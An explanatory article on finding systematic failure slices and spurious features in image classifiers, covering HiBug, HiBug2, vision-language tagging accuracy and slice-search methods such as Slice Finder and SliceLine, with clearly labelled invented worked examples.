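# Human-interpretable model debugging: finding failure slices and spurious features with HiBug and related tools

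## Systematic errors, error slices and spurious features

Model debugging means finding the inputs on which a trained machine-learning model fails, explaining the failures, and changing the model or its data to prevent them. Human-interpretable debugging produces descriptions of failures that a person can read and act on, such as "men wearing lipstick" or "stop signs in snow", whereas older tools might have returned a folder of misclassified photographs. Much of this research concerns image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures how to label new ones. HiBug (2023) and its successor HiBug2 (2025) are human-interpretable debugging tools developed with Qiang Xu's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

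An error is systematic when a model repeatedly fails on inputs that share a feature, so a developer can expect it to fail on other inputs with that feature. Every model also makes mistakes that have nothing in common, such as one on a blurred photo and another on a mislabeled one. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable feature or combination of features, and an error slice is one on which the model does markedly worse than it does overall. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) point out that a single example can belong to several slices, such as a chest X-ray that is a side view, shows an elderly patient and has a tube in it.

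### Why average accuracy hides the problem

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model's overall area under the ROC curve was 0.87, on a measure where guessing earns 0.5 and ranking every sick patient above every healthy one earns 1. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test cases by hand and scored the two groups separately. The model scored 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without, so it was weakest on the untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. This didn't show in the overall score because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the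 test set had a drain.

If a dataset splits into groups that do not overlap, overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data. A group that makes up 2% of the data can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, even if the model gets every member wrong. Developers usually cannot look up the accuracy on such a group, because nobody has recorded which examples belong to it. For example, the label "pneumothorax" does not show whether the patient has a chest drain.

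The X-ray study is seven years old, but later models still have the problem. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and cites 2025 work in which skin-lesion classifiers did consistently worse on melanoma, the minority class, across the standard benchmarks.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model to tell whether the person in a photo is wearing lipstick, then tests it on 1,000 photos. The numbers in this example are invented, but the idea comes from *HiBug* (2023), in which Chen, Li and Xu trained a real lipstick classifier on deliberately biased photos of celebrities to see whether their tool would catch the fault.

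| Group | Photos | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with lipstick | 400 | 380 | 95.0% |
| Women without lipstick | 100 | 60 | 60.0% |
| Men with lipstick | 20 | 6 | 30.0% |
| Men without lipstick | 480 | 470 | 97.9% |
| All women | 500 | 440 | 88.0% |
| All men | 500 | 476 | 95.2% |
| Everyone with lipstick | 420 | 386 | 91.9% |
| Everyone without lipstick | 580 | 530 | 91.4% |
| All photos | 1,000 | 916 | 91.6% |

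The photos form a validation set, which is labelled data that developers keep out of training and use to look for errors. Training photos would be unsuitable because deep-learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly, so mistakes on that data give little information about how a model will behave on new data (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*).

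Gender in the table is an attribute, a property that examples can have, and "male" is a tag, one of the values that the attribute can take. (The HiBug paper calls tags "attribute values".) The model does worst by far on men with lipstick, at 30% accuracy, but a developer who checks one attribute at a time would miss this. Accuracy with and without lipstick differs by no more than half a point. When the examples are split by gender, the model seems to do better on men, which could mislead a developer into collecting more photos of women. The errors on men with lipstick have little effect on the overall accuracy for men because there are 24 times as many men without lipstick.

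*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a more extreme case, in which a classifier gives a positive label to all black men and white women and to no one else. If the four groups are equally large, half of each gender and half of each race get a positive label. The classifier therefore looks fair when race and gender are checked separately, even though the two together completely determine the label.

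The usual measure of "markedly worse" is the performance gap, which is accuracy on the reference data minus accuracy on the group. The reference data may be the whole validation set or all examples of one class. Men with lipstick have a gap of 61.6 points against all photos and 61.9 against everyone with lipstick. Women without lipstick have a gap of 31.6 points against all photos. If the developer sets the threshold at 20 points, both groups count as error slices. In its loosest setting, HiBug counts any slice below the model's overall accuracy. Under that rule "everyone without lipstick" would also qualify, although its gap of 0.2 points is too small to matter to a developer.

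A slice needs more than a low score to be useful. Kearns and colleagues note that anyone can accuse an imperfect classifier of failing the group of items it misclassified. Accuracy on that group is always zero, so the accusation is uninformative. A useful slice must therefore also have a describable feature. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires slices to be both underperforming and coherent, where coherence is the degree to which a slice's members fit one description.

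### Spurious features and rare cases

A rule that ignores the mouth and labels every woman "lipstick" and every man "no lipstick" would be right on 880 of the 1,000 invented photos. The trained model is right on 916, only 3.6 percentage points better. It also predicts "lipstick" for 40 of the 100 women who wear none, but for only 10 of the 480 men who wear none. It looks very much as though the model relies substantially on gender.

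Gender would then be a spurious feature, meaning one that the model relies on because it correlated with the label in training, although it does not determine the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes the correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. In its running example, a set of bird photos, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a model that learns the backgrounds will do well on most photos but fail on a landbird at a lake.

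Some of these correlations exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collected the data. If one photographer supplied all the waterbird photos and signed each one, the signature would predict the label. Models learn both kinds because training rewards the right label however the model reaches it. When the background is easier to learn than the shape of a bill, or varies less between photos, the model tends to use the background.

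Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey notes that for someone sorting birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's own features would be the distraction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) starts from the stricter definition common in statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. By that definition, the link between the tide and the night's brightness is spurious, since the moon's phase accounts for both and moving the tide would not change the light. The link is still stable and could be useful for prediction. Calling a correlation spurious in this sense requires judging what causes what, which is harder than computing an accuracy. In debugging, the model's purpose often determines which features count as spurious. For example, a person who asks for a lipstick detector wants it to respond to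 lipstick.

A model can also fail on a slice because the training data held few examples of it. Such a slice is called a rare case. Men with lipstick could be one, if they were as scarce in training as they are among the 1,000 photos. The model could also fail on them because of the gender shortcut, for both reasons, or because of wrong labels. The table does not show which explanation is right, and finding the cause of a failure is a separate task.

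### What a developer needs to know before acting

Error slices matter because people take expensive actions based on them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) imagine a company that tests a detector for self-driving cars on dash-cam footage. The company can't yet act on a set of photos with missed stop signs. Once someone describes the failures in words ("the model fails to identify stop signs in snowy environments"), the company can send cars to snowy regions to gather data, or delay the launch there. Johnson and colleagues call such a statement a hypothesis, meaning a description of a group on which someone believes the model underperforms.

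The belief may be wrong. If the model does just as well in snow, the company has spent its money on the wrong problem, and the attempted fix may make the model worse for other groups. So the developer needs to know whether the model also does worse on new examples that match the description, not just on the photos that inspired it.

The size of a slice also matters. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) calls for every subset to be large enough for statistically meaningful results. In the invented table, 6 correct out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 52%, which is wide but still far below 91.6%. With 2 correct out of 5, the interval would be about 12% to 77%, too wide for a developer to rely on much.

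The developer also needs some idea of the cause, since adding photos of men wearing lipstick might fix errors caused by too few examples but not those caused by mislabelled data. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. The patients without chest drains were a minority of the cases, but they most needed the diagnosis.

### Debugging by hand

For the HiBug paper, Chen, Li and Xu asked machine-learning developers how they debug their models. The developers typically went through all the failures, tried to summarise the patterns ad hoc, collected new data that matched those patterns, and retrained the model. The paper reports these conversations only briefly and doesn't say how many developers took part, but other accounts agree with it. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe practitioners who combine manual inspection with visual explanations of single predictions. They warn that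 this method is slow and open to confirmation bias, because people tend to find the patterns they already suspect.

The lipstick example shows another weakness of looking only at failures. The model misclassifies 84 photos: 40 of women without lipstick, 20 of women with lipstick, 14 of men with lipstick and 10 of men without. It fails on 5% of the women with lipstick (20 of 400) and 70% of the men with lipstick (14 of 20). Someone who sees only the failures may conclude that women with lipstick are the bigger problem, because there are more of them. Calculating the error rates requires knowing which of the 916 correctly classified photos show women or men with lipstick.

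Developers can avoid some of this by deciding in advance which groups to check and labelling every test example by group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for hip fractures and found that a model's sensitivity (the share of real fractures it detects) was 98.1% overall but only 90.0% on subtle fractures. The labelling took a radiologist's time, and the approach covers only groups chosen in advance. Reports from users can reveal failures that developers did not anticipate. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) presents Deblinder, a tool with which developers sort such reports, form hypotheses and search the web for more images to test them on. Its designers considered the reports strong evidence of systematic failure, but insufficient to show that a failure generalises.

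### The workflow, and two ways to order it

Newer tools automate parts of the same routine. The developer runs the model on a validation set, finds error slices, describes each as a hypothesis and tests the hypothesis on further examples. If the hypothesis holds, the developer looks for the cause and tries to repair it by changing the data or the model so that the model no longer fails on the slice. The developer then tests the model again, because a repair can fail or cause errors elsewhere.

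Many of the tools rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model uses to represent inputs so that similar inputs lie close together. These tools also use vision-language models, which relate images to text. CLIP, for instance, places images and phrases in the same space, so a program can measure how well a phrase fits an image. BLIP can answer questions about an image.

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, sort most tools by whether the describing comes before or after the grouping.

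Tag-then-slice methods tag every example, as HiBug does with a vision-language model, and then look for combinations of tags where the model's accuracy is low. The tags give each slice a readable description, but these methods miss failures that depend on an attribute nobody proposed, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as attributes are added.

Slice-then-tag methods group errors in an embedding, as Domino does with CLIP, and then have a person or another model describe each group. They don't need a list of attributes at the start, but inputs close together in an embedding may not share any single feature that a person could name.

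Konforti and colleagues object that both types of tool get their words from an auxiliary model, which has its own biases and no access to the workings of the model under test. A description can then fit the photos well and still misstate why the model failed on them. Their alternative draws its explanations from inside the model, but it applies only to models built to predict human-readable concepts first and then the label from those concepts, which excludes ordinary classifiers.

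## Labelling images with readable attributes

Tools that group photos by tag to find failures need several tags for every photo, but a validation set for a lipstick classifier, for example, usually records only whether the person is wearing lipstick. HiBug gets the missing tags from pre-trained models, and all its later findings depend on those tags.

### How HiBug builds its table of tags

The user starts by asking ChatGPT a question about the task, and writing this question is the only step that requires a person. For the lipstick classifier, Chen and colleagues asked, "Can you list some attributes to describe human appearance?" ChatGPT's suggestions included ten attributes with several possible tags each, such as gender, age and hair colour, and ten yes-or-no attributes, such as wearing glasses or having a beard. Some, like height and nail polish, are of little use for photos of faces,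 and the researchers kept only a selection.

Each attribute then needs a list of tags, such as hair colours. HiBug takes the tags from the images because ChatGPT has no access to the dataset, so its suggestions may not match the photos. BLIP, the vision-language model, turns each image into an embedding. HiBug clusters the embeddings and picks representative images from the clusters. It then prompts BLIP about each representative, using the template "What is the [attribute] of the [object] in the image?", and pools the answers into one list of tags per attribute.

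Asking the questions about every image would take far longer and would probably add few new answers, because similar images tend to get similar answers. Using only representative images works better for common tags than for rare ones. If five photos in ten thousand show someone with green hair, the representatives may include none of them, and in that case "green" will be missing from the list.

Finally, BLIP tags the whole dataset by zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories without training on examples of them. For each attribute, it picks the tag from the list that best fits the image, so if green were not listed as a hair colour, a person with green hair would get the closest listed colour.

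The result is an attribute matrix, with a row for each image and a column for each attribute. These two rows use tags from the HiBug paper's lipstick experiment:

| Image | Gender | Age | Hair colour | Skin | Emotion | Beard | Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | Young | Brown | White | Pensive | No | No |
| 2 | Female | Young | Blonde | White | Serious | No | No |

The classifier was right on 60% of the validation images with the first set of tags, 81% of those with the second, and about 91% overall. Emotion is not among ChatGPT's published suggestions, so a user may have added it, which HiBug's interface allows.

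### What HiBug2 changed

In the HiBug2 paper, Chen and colleagues criticize the original HiBug for producing inconsistent tags. When they ran it on a pose-estimation dataset, where the task is to locate the joints of a person's body, the tags for age included "young", "teens" and "12", and those for skin tone included both "gray" and "Asian". If a model fails on teenagers, tags like these split the failures across several slices, each smaller and harder to notice than the whole group.

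The other criticism, that HiBug's attributes mostly describe the main object and neglect its surroundings, seems only partly fair. For a ten-class image task in the original paper, ChatGPT suggested photo background, lighting, perspective and time of day. It suggested no such attributes for lipstick, but that question was about human appearance. HiBug's coverage depends heavily on how the user words the question.

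HiBug2 relies less on that one question. After interviewing engineers and analysing common errors, its developers settled on three groups of attributes: main object (such as the colour of someone's clothes), background (such as clutter) and global, meaning the whole image (such as sharpness or camera angle). They also distinguished errors that come from the make-up of the data from those that come from the difficulty of the task, and they use a different method to find attributes relevant to each.

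For errors that come from the data, HiBug2 shows GPT pairs of images from the dataset and asks for attributes that distinguish them. For example, a photo of a bear behind a fence and one of a bear in a forest could suggest the attribute "is a man-made object present", which someone thinking about bears in general might not consider. This attribute proved useful in debugging BLIP as a bear classifier, because BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained a man-made object, such as a zoo's iron fence.

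For errors that come from the task, HiBug2 prompts GPT to list what would make the task hard. In classification, the prompt requests attributes that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. For bears, one such attribute is colour, since a ResNet18 classifier in the experiments had difficulty distinguishing white teddy bears from polar bears. In object detection and pose estimation, the prompts cover things that make an object or a joint hard to locate, such as another object in front of it.

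Some independent evidence supports looking at the images when choosing attributes. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested whether CLIP could classify ImageNet photos using descriptions instead of class names. Descriptions that a language model had written from the class names gave 15.5% accuracy, while attributes chosen for how well they matched the images gave 23.8%. Choosing from the language model's own pool by how well they matched the images also improved accuracy. But an attribute that identifies a class may not explain why a model fails on that class.

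A test closer to debugging supports the opposite conclusion. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated descriptions of possible failures from a language model's general knowledge and from image captions. They scored each source by the share of its ten best matches for an expert-defined failure group that actually belonged to the group. General knowledge alone scored 0.62, captions alone 0.21, and the two together 0.73, which is a reason to use both, as HiBug2 does.

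HiBug2 also reverses the order in which HiBug collects tags. GPT first drafts a list of tags for each attribute without using the data, which sets how fine the distinctions should be. Yes-or-no attributes get only the tags "yes" and "no". HiBug2 then checks a subset of the validation images and adds any missing tags. After that, it finalizes the lists and assigns every image one tag per attribute.

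Some attributes don't apply to every image. A close-up may show no background, and a photo of someone's face won't show how their trousers fit. HiBug2 has a "not visible" tag for such attributes so that GPT doesn't have to guess.

The tool also uses fixed rules to check that each attribute is known and that each tag comes from that attribute's list. GPT reviews its own attributes for overlap and relevance, and the prompts include worked examples. Chen and colleagues report "minimal issues" with correctness, but they give no error rate alongside that statement. The rules can reject "fluffy" as a hair colour, but they can't detect that someone tagged "blonde" has brown hair. The GPT review can also miss overlaps. The final list for pose estimation includes both a "pose" attribute with the tag "sitting" and a separate yes-or-no attribute, "is sitting".

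The paper compares the tools on a photo of a white van from an object-detection task. Domino describes it with the words "van" and "delivery". HiBug produces "color: white" and "make: van", although a van is not a make. HiBug2 gives the shape as "van" and the colour as "white", and adds that the object is undamaged and fully visible, that the background clutter is high and that the image is sharp. Only HiBug2 reports clutter and sharpness, which could well affect whether a detector finds the van. The developers chose this single image, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools differ in general.

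### How tagging errors can hide a rare failure

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT sometimes assigns the wrong tag, but argue that this is unlikely to affect which slices HiBug2 identifies, because a few misplaced images typically don't change a slice's average accuracy. Whether this holds depends on how common the tag is.

In an invented example, a validation set has 1,000 images, 20 of which show people in helmets. The model is right on 30% of the helmet images and 92% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 90.8%. A tagger correctly tags 90% of the helmet images (18) but also gives the helmet tag to 5% of the others (49). Most of the 67 images it tags therefore show no helmet.

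| Images with the helmet tag | Number | Accuracy | Expected number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in helmets | 18 | 30% | 5.4 |
| Other people, tagged by mistake | 49 | 92% | 45.1 |
| Total | 67 | 75.3% | 50.5 |

The real performance gap is 60.8 points, but the gap on the tagged images is only 15.4. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues required a gap of at least 20 points for an error slice, so HiBug2 would have missed this one.

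For a common group, the same tagger returns nearly the right set of people. If 400 of the 1,000 people wore helmets, it would return 360 of them along with 30 people without helmets, and the measured accuracy on the slice would be about 35% instead of the true 30%. The argument for HiBug2 holds in this case but can fail for rare tags, which is a problem because the tool is meant to find rare cases.

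Wrongly added images cause most of the error in a rare group's measured accuracy. If the tagger found all 20 helmets but still made 49 false additions, measured accuracy would hardly change, at 74%. If it found only 18 but wrongly tagged 1% of the other images instead of 5%, measured accuracy would fall to about 52%, and the slice would be easy to spot.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. The tagger's precision is the share of images with a tag that are correctly tagged. The error rate measured on a tagged slice is the precision times the error rate on the correctly tagged images, plus one minus the precision times the error rate on the wrongly tagged ones. In the helmet example, precision is 18 out of 67, or 27%, so the measured error rate is about 0.27 × 70%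 + 0.73 × 8%, or 25%.

They also show how to work backwards to the true error rate:

true error rate = (*e* × *q* − *u* × (1 − *p*)) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

Here *e* is the error rate on images with the tag, *u* is the error rate on images without it, *p* is the tagger's precision, and *q* is the share of untagged images that lack the feature. Filling in the helmet numbers (*e* = 24.7%, *u* = 8.1%, *p* = 26.9% and *q* = 99.8%) recovers the true error rate of 70%.

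To use the formula, a developer must estimate *p* and *q*, normally by checking some tags by hand. The corrected accuracy is sensitive to those estimates when the group is small. If the developer estimated precision at 35% instead of 27%, the corrected accuracy would be 44% instead of 30%.

The formula also assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. Their tagger, CLIP, recognises gender, age and skin colour well in portraits of celebrities but does worse on pedestrians in street scenes, who may be badly lit, partly hidden or in unusual poses. The same conditions can easily confuse the model the developer is testing.

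When that happens, tagging errors can also make the model appear to fail on a slice where it doesn't. Suppose the model is right on 92% of people in helmets, the same as its overall accuracy, but the 49 images tagged as helmets by mistake are dark ones, on which it is right only 60% of the time. Measured accuracy on the helmet slice would then be 69%, and a developer might collect more photos of helmets to fix a problem caused by lighting.

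Looking through the 67 tagged images would expose either mistake within minutes. But it is hard to know which slices to check, since a diluted one may not stand out in a list of hundreds. Slices that combine several tags also miss more of the images that belong in them. If the tagger finds 90% of the true members for each of three tags, and its mistakes are unrelated, only about 73% of the images that belong in the slice will carry all three.

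### How accurate recent taggers are

Recent tests suggest that a precision of 27% is plausible for unusual or vaguely named things. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL tag two datasets that people had already labelled. COCO covers 80 common kinds of object. Their version of Objects365 covers 251 kinds, many of them less common. The table gives results for the larger of the two model versions they tested, averaged over the kinds of object. Recall is the share of true cases that the tagger finds.

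| Method | COCO precision | COCO recall | Objects365 precision | Objects365 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from a list of objects | 71.5% | 94.0% | 32.0% | 82.6% |
| Yes-or-no question for each object | 79.9% | 90.4% | 42.2% | 73.9% |
| TagLLM (both, with clearer names) | 87.2% | 87.7% | 55.0% | 67.1% |

When Qwen3-VL chooses from a list, it finds more objects but also names more that aren't there. Xie and colleagues think this happens because the model writes its answers one after another and, when an object is hard to see, relies on what usually appears with the objects it has already named. HiBug2 gets all the tags for an image from a single query, which saves a lot of time but may have a similar effect.

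Some mistakes come from the words themselves. "Mask" in Objects365 means a face mask, "marker" means a pen, and "tie" can refer to any kind of knot. The team's own system, TagLLM, first gets candidates from lists and then checks each one with a yes-or-no question in which the name is clearer. Precision improves considerably, but on Objects365 about a third of all the tags are still wrong by the human labels. (The 55.0% in the table is lower than that implies because it gives every kind of object equal weight, however rare.)

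Xie and colleagues also trained image classifiers on TagLLM's tags, and these scored only 0.5 to 1.4 points below classifiers trained on human labels. This result is less reassuring for debugging, because training on many thousands of images can tolerate much more noise than an accuracy computed from twenty images can.

Human labels aren't always right, which makes a tagger's precision hard to measure. In *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) asked three open models whether each of 67 attributes was present in 8,000 photos. The models rarely missed an attribute that people had marked, but they reported many that people hadn't. The researchers then took five attributes on which the models agreed most and, for each, examined 50 photos where all three models reported the attribute but the human labels didn't include it.

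The models were right in 64% of these disputed cases for age group and 70% for spectators, but only 22% for hair colour and 18% for gender. Many of the mistakes involved statues, drawings and dolls, which the researchers did not count as people. So a tagger can be better than its measured precision suggests, but agreement between several models doesn't prove that they are right.

The "not visible" tag may be the hardest for a model to use well. In *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models*, Shukla and Sonalkar (2026) tested nine set-ups of OpenAI and Google models on 5,000 fashion photos with 18 attributes. For 16 of these attributes, the right answer could be that the attribute wasn't visible or didn't apply, such as coat fabric when nobody is wearing a coat. The best model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 64.0% over all the answers.

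The best score was 70.8% on visible attributes and 37.1%, from GPT-5, on recognising that an attribute did not apply. The models tended to name a value anyway, and letting two of the Google models reason for longer did not make them noticeably more accurate. In HiBug2, such errors would put people without coats in a slice for cotton coats, diluting it just as the false helmets do. The study used one dataset and one prompt, so a different prompt might do better.

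All three studies appeared in January or February 2026 and tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be more accurate. Trying one is fairly cheap, since tagging the 5,000 fashion photos cost between about $3 and $131, depending on the model. HiBug is modular, so users can replace its tagger. HiBug2 relies on GPT, though its developers planned versions that use other models.

### When the language model never proposes the attribute

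Even a perfect tagger can only assign tags for attributes on the list. If no one proposes gender, the attribute matrix has no gender column, and no slice can be based on gender. In the invented lipstick example, a developer without that column would see no sign of the failure on men with lipstick.

Sometimes a related attribute reveals the failure but suggests the wrong cause. If the matrix had a column for hair length, the slice "lipstick, short hair" would probably contain many of the men and have low accuracy. The developer might then collect photos of women with short hair, which would do little to improve accuracy on the men.

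Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the HiBug paper that ChatGPT may fail to suggest relevant attributes for uncommon tasks, and that failures tied to a missing attribute may go undetected. In their test on models with planted correlations, HiBug failed to identify the right attribute in about 15% of cases, though later steps may have caused some of those failures. HiBug2's comparisons and questions about difficulty should leave fewer attributes missing, but they still depend on which images GPT is given and what it detects in them.

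Gannamaneni and colleagues take their attributes from safety experts instead. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system has to work. For a pedestrian detector, this could include a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and how much of their body is hidden. Starting from such a list guarantees that the tool checks everything the experts consider important, but it doesn't help with failures they didn't foresee.

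Some failures are hard to express as tags. Zhang and colleagues, who work on object detection, cite a bicycle partly hidden by a person and a dumpster that looks like a truck. HiBug2 can tag the bicycle as partly hidden, but the tag doesn't record what is hiding it. A developer could add "hidden by a person" as a separate attribute, but would first have to suspect that it mattered. When the team ran HiBug2 with the newer GPT-5.2, it produced 3,666 slices, but an automated judge found no related slice for 29% of the failure groups that experts had defined.

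## Searching combinations of attributes for low accuracy

Once every image is tagged, checking a combination of tags only requires selecting the images that have all of them and counting how many the model got right. The search is hard because there are so many combinations.

### How fast combinations multiply

A slice can use any number of the available attributes, with one tag from each. In the HiBug2 paper, Chen and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of slices:

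number of slices ≤ C(*n*, 1) × *m* + C(*n*, 2) × *m*² + … + C(*n*, *n*) × *m*ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of attributes, *m* is the largest number of tags that any attribute has, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* attributes out of *n*. For ten attributes with four tags each, the first three terms are:

| Attributes in the slice | Ways to choose them | Tag combinations for each choice | Slices |
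|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 45 | 16 | 720 |
| 3 | 120 | 64 | 7,680 |
| Up to 3 | | | 8,440 |

Allowing slices to combine up to ten attributes raises the total to 9,765,624. The total also grows with the number of attributes available. Chen and colleagues ran HiBug2 with as many as 72, which at four tags each would give 3.8 million slices with exactly three attributes.

A brute-force search checks every image against every slice, so 8,440 slices and 20,000 images would take about 169 million checks. That is feasible, but slices also get smaller as they get more specific. If 1,000 photos were spread evenly over the 64 tag combinations of three attributes, each slice would hold about 16 photos. Adding a fourth attribute with four tags would reduce that to about four, too few to learn much about the model.

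### HiBug: single tags or full combinations

The original HiBug avoids most of this work. It either checks each tag separately or groups images that match on every attribute. In the second case, each image belongs to exactly one group, so there can't be more groups than images. HiBug goes through the dataset once, counts the images and correct predictions in each group, and then calculates the accuracies. The HiBug paper reports that this took 1.06 seconds for 4,536 combinations and 20,000 images.

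The method can miss failures that depend on only two or three tags. In the invented lipstick example, the model is right on 30% of the 20 men with lipstick. Suppose the developer also tags hair colour, age, emotion and skin tone, with four tags each. The 20 men could now fall into 256 groups, and many of them would be alone in theirs. No group would show that the model fails on men with lipstick in general. Checking one tag at a time would also miss this failure, because it depends on gender and lipstick together.

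Small groups also produce many low scores. The 20,000 images average between four and five per combination across the 4,536 combinations. HiBug's real lipstick classifier was right on 90.6% of the validation images, so under the loosest threshold one mistake turns any group of ten or fewer images into an error slice. In one test, error slices rose from 49 to 288 as the validation set grew from 500 to 15,000 images. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the wider range of tags in the larger set.

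Full combinations are also hard to interpret. HiBug's classifier scored 60% on the pensive young men, who share seven tags, and a developer can't tell which tags matter.

### HiBug2: adding one tag at a time

HiBug2 searches the partial combinations that HiBug skips. It relies on the fact that adding a tag to a slice can never increase the number of images but can raise or lower the accuracy. A slice's accuracy is the weighted average of the accuracies with and without the tag, so unless those two are equal, one must be higher than the average and the other lower. For example, accuracy is 88.0% for "women", 95.0% for "women with lipstick" and 60.0% for "women without lipstick".

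A search can safely discard a slice that is too small, because every narrower slice inside it will be at least as small. But discarding a slice for its high accuracy is risky, because a narrower slice inside it may have low accuracy. For example, the model's accuracy on "men" and on "everyone with lipstick" is above its overall 91.6%, so a search that discarded both would never reach "men with lipstick".

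HiBug2 uses a breadth-first search, checking all slices with one tag before those with two, and so on. It drops every slice with fewer than 10 images. To build the next level, it joins pairs of surviving slices that share all but one attribute. For example, "men, lipstick" and "men, brown hair" combine into "men, lipstick, brown hair". To count the images in the new slice, HiBug2 looks only at those in a parent slice. If 20 of 1,000 images showed men with lipstick, it would check the hair colour in only those 20. If only nine showed brown hair, it would drop the slice and never try adding a fourth tag.

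After the search, HiBug2 removes slices on which the model does better than on their parents. For example, if the model scored 30% on men with lipstick and 40% on men with lipstick and glasses, HiBug2 would remove the narrower slice because "glasses" would only distract from the lower score. But the rule doesn't require a minimum drop in accuracy, so a slice with a tag unrelated to the errors can stay on the list if the model happens to score slightly lower on it than on its parent.

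Chen and colleagues found that HiBug2 was about 115 times faster than brute force for slices with three attributes and 510 times faster for slices with four. But brute force is a weak baseline. Compared with a breadth-first search without early dropping or joining, HiBug2 was 12 times faster for three attributes and 7 times faster for four. Most of the 510-fold gain therefore comes from looking only at the parent's images.

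The search is so fast that tagging takes over 95% of HiBug2's running time. A full run on 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 parallel requests. The tags and counts don't depend on the model being debugged, so after retraining it a developer only has to recalculate the accuracies and filter the slices again, which takes a few seconds.

A higher minimum slice size makes the search faster but excludes more small groups. *AutoSlicer* (2022), which describes a similar search, reports that raising the minimum sharply reduces the number of slices to explore. In HiBug2, a group with nine images in the validation set can't appear in the results, however badly the model does on it. The remedy for rare cases is to collect more validation data, because a lower minimum would admit slices too small to trust.

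### Slice Finder and SliceLine

Before HiBug, researchers had worked on this search with tabular data. A table of census records already has columns such as education and marital status, so it needs no tagger.

Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues presented in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), also starts with single conditions and adds one at a time. For each slice, it compares the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, with the average loss on the rest of the data. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by a typical standard deviation of the individual losses. If a slice's effect size reaches a threshold set by the user and the slice passes a significance test, Slice Finder reports it and adds no more conditions to it. It ranks slices by fewest conditions, then by largest size, then by largest effect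 size, and stops when it has found as many as the user requested.

To test the search, Chung and colleagues flipped half the labels in randomly chosen slices and checked which methods recovered those slices. On synthetic data, Slice Finder was consistently more accurate than a decision tree, which can't return overlapping slices, and much more accurate than clustering.

Stopping at the first bad slice keeps the descriptions short, but it can hide a smaller group where most of the errors occur. The model in the lipstick example makes 40 errors on the 100 women without lipstick. Suppose 36 of those errors are on the 40 women who wear eye makeup. Accuracy would then be 10% on these women and 93% on the other 60. If each error counts as a loss of 1, "women without lipstick" has an effect size of about 0.93, well above the 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in several experiments. Slice Finder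 would therefore report the whole group without splitting it by eye makeup. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021) criticise the stopping rule for this reason in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*. Their method calculates the result for every combination above a minimum size, and they report that 100,000 combinations take about a dozen seconds.

SliceLine drops the stopping rule as well. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, give each slice a score that combines its error rate and its size:

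score = α × (*e*ₛ / *e* − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n* / *n*ₛ − 1)

Here *e*ₛ is the average error on the slice, *e* is the average error on all the data, *n*ₛ is the number of examples in the slice and *n* is the number in the whole dataset. The first part rewards a high error rate, and the second penalises a small slice. The user sets the weight α, which can be up to 1. The full dataset always scores zero, and SliceLine returns the slices with the highest scores above zero. For the invented lipstick data, the scores are:

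| Group | Photos | Error rate | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with lipstick | 20 | 70.0% | −20.83 | 1.70 | 4.52 |
| Women without lipstick | 100 | 40.0% | −2.62 | 2.49 | 3.12 |
| All women | 500 | 12.0% | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Everyone without lipstick | 580 | 8.6% | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Women without lipstick rank first at α = 0.9 because there are more of them, but men with lipstick rank first at 0.95 because the model fails on them more often. The score can't determine which order is better, so the user has to decide how much group size should count.

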